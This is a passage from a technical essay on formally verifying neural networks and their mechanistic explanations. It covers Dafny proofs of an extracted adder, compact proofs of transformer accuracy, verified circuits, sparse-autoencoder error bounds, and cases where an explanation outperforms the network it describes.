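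A nonlinear update can both count and correct errors. For example, the rule h′ = h + 1 − sin(2πh)/(4π) turns 3 into exactly 4 and 3.1 into 4.053, which roughly halves the error. A network with finitely many ReLU units can do both only over a limited range of integers, because its update consists of finitely many linear pieces.

The argument also works for clusters, with s as the smallest distance between their centres. An automaton has finitely many states and input symbols, so there are finitely many transitions to check; the binary adder has 16, from four clusters and four pairs of digits. The check uses a ball around each centre, all with the same radius, less than s/2. If the update maps every ball into the ball around the correct next centre for each input symbol, and the output is correct throughout each ball, then the automaton is exact for inputs of every length. Such a proof would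 answer the equivalence queries that Weiss and colleagues could only approximate. Kolen's three-unit network would fail this check with any small set of clusters, because its update moves nearby states apart.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a counter makes an error of 0.001 at each step and the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and a typical total error reaches 0.5 only after about 250,000 steps. Errors may also lie in directions that never affect the output. To prove that the condition holds, one has to derive L and η from the weights, because they must hold for every state within the allowed error and not only for sampled hidden states.

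### A proof about the program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and an automated theorem prover checks that the code meets this specification for all permitted inputs. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to verify the binary adder that MIPS had extracted. They translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and added annotations for the verifier.

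The most important annotation is the condition that, at the start of each pass through the loop, one variable holds the carry from the digits already added. Dafny checked that this condition is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps it true. It then proved that the program's output equals ordinary ten-bit addition, which drops any carry out of the tenth place, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. The theorem covers only ten-bit numbers, although Michaud and colleagues describe it as covering any binary numbers. The reasoning about the carry would work at any length.

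This proof verifies only the program. The Dafny code does not include the network's weights, so the theorem would still be true if the network made mistakes. To extend the proof to the network, one would also have to prove that the network follows the program, for example by checking the 16 transitions as described above.

### Proofs about the network's weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an interpretation of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward step, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

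Each shorter proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The interpretation is a guide to writing a fast program. In these transformers, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 7, 40, 41, 12, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the transformer outputs 41.

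The first shortcut relies on a head's output being a weighted average. If the transformer is right on related inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 7, 7, 41, 12 and 40, 40, 41, 12, it must also be right on the original input with four different numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

Faster proofs calculate the worst case for different parts of the transformer separately, which can waste information. Suppose two parts add 0 and 10 to the right answer's lead on some inputs, and 10 and 0 on others. The lead is always 10, but adding the two separate worst cases guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average contribution of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In this example, that restores the full 10. The average results for some of their 102 proof strategies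 were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Separate worst cases, with averaging | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Separate worst cases, without averaging | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. When proofs of the same length simplified the attention scores, they gave better guarantees for transformers whose real scores were closer to the simplified ones. A tight bound therefore guarantees accuracy and is also evidence that the interpretation is faithful.

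The main obstacle was error with no known structure. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use any information about their signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest that estimates of typical error might work better, but these would not be worst-case proofs.

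### A proof that compares a network with its description

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared networks directly with an idealised description. They trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to compose permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations form 14,400 pairs.

According to this explanation, the networks learn small sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange. For three objects, such a set could be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two objects reflects the triangle, and cycling all three rotates it. For five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The hidden units work with pairs of these vectors, so a complete circuit for this set needs at least 25 units.

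The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network with exactly this structure.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score. The idealised network's symmetry makes this margin the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one calculation is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

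For example, if the margin is 8 and the real network could reduce it by at most 5, the right answer still leads by at least 3 in that network. The network and its description must therefore give the same answer on every pair counted in the last step, even though their scores differ.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. This speed advantage should grow with the size of the task. For permutations of six objects and the same number of hidden units, testing every pair would take about 216 times as long as it did here, while the proof would take about 36 times as long.

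For roughly half the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these networks worked differently from the explanation; in some, for example, the hidden units did not cover all the pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks with no known deviation from the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from an earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues, but the proof guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by intervening on the network's internal values. When Wu and colleagues made the same interventions on a network that could not work in the proposed way, the results also favored the explanation, so such tests can appear to support a wrong explanation. The 0% bound does not refute the explanation either, because the proof may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

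*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes how a network performs modular addition more briefly than a table of every input and output would. The ReLU units together approximate an integral, much as a sum of narrow strips approximates an area. Wu and colleagues note that this description makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs of such bounds as a general way to grade explanations, in which a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

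### Guarantees for larger networks

Recent work applies formal guarantees to larger networks, but mostly for small regions of input or single layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a subset of a network's units that should reproduce the network's outputs while all other units stay at fixed values. A verifier runs the network and the circuit side by side and tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around chosen images.

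Across four image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while all the circuits chosen with the verifier did. The verified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 16 units instead of 13 for handwritten digits. Sampling took less than a second per circuit on average, whereas verification took between 3 and 50 minutes.

Hadad and colleagues also give a small example in which complete agreement does not identify a unique circuit. A network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, combines six components with XOR, and its output always equals x₂. One component computes x₂. Another computes x₁ and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂, and the XOR of those two is also x₂. The first component alone and the other two together are therefore different circuits that both agree with the network on all four possible inputs.

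In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested networks that researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a language model. One kind, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features and then reconstructs it. Ladner and Althoff calculated upper bounds on the reconstruction error over regions containing the hidden states for a sentence and for versions with synonyms. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the bound for any coordinate was typically below 1, which is similar in size to the changes that the altered sentences caused in the model itself.

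The limits were much higher in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the proof method was not the only cause of the rise. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the certified error by about 90%. Even then, the proof guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

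Combining the guarantees for separate layers can make the error bound grow with each layer, as it can with each time step in a recurrent network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives an inequality like the one for rounding, with layers in place of time steps. If each layer can triple existing errors and adds 0.1 of its own, the bounds after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0. The method gave informative bounds for a single feed-forward layer of a language model with 33 million weights, but not for the whole model.

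This method uses a crosscoder, which describes many layers with one shared list of features. The proof is simplest when one feature dominates the input to each feed-forward unit, so the researchers added a training penalty to encourage this. When they kept only the strongest feature for each unit in one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The penalty makes the description easier to check, but it also partly imposes the resulting structure.

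Small networks can also be hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) created *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding even these.

### When the description outperforms the network

A description that solves a task more accurately than the network it came from cannot be faithful to that network. The two must disagree on a share of the inputs at least as large as the difference between their accuracies. On unseen pairs, Swaroop's rebuilt networks scored 95.8% and the originals scored 0.40%, so the two could agree on at most 4.6% of those pairs.

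A replacement can match a model's accuracy while getting different examples right. In DISCOVER's syllogism test, GPT-OSS and a replacement each scored 76%, but they might both be right on as few as 52% of the examples.

Kolen allowed that an engineer who only wants a working program can accept one that corrects the network's errors. But someone who has to predict how the network will behave needs a program that also reproduces its errors, such as the LSTM's acceptance of 25.net.

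If a network sometimes adds wrongly, a faithful program for it must fail a correctness check like the one in Dafny. The failure is useful because the network also adds wrongly on any input where the program does. A program that silently corrected the network's errors would pass, and we would learn nothing about the network from the check.

Overall agreement can also hide this problem when the network is usually right, as with Huang and colleagues' sorting transformer. If a network gets 5% of inputs wrong, a program that is always right agrees with it 95% of the time but predicts none of its mistakes. Researchers could detect this by measuring agreement separately on the inputs the network gets wrong.
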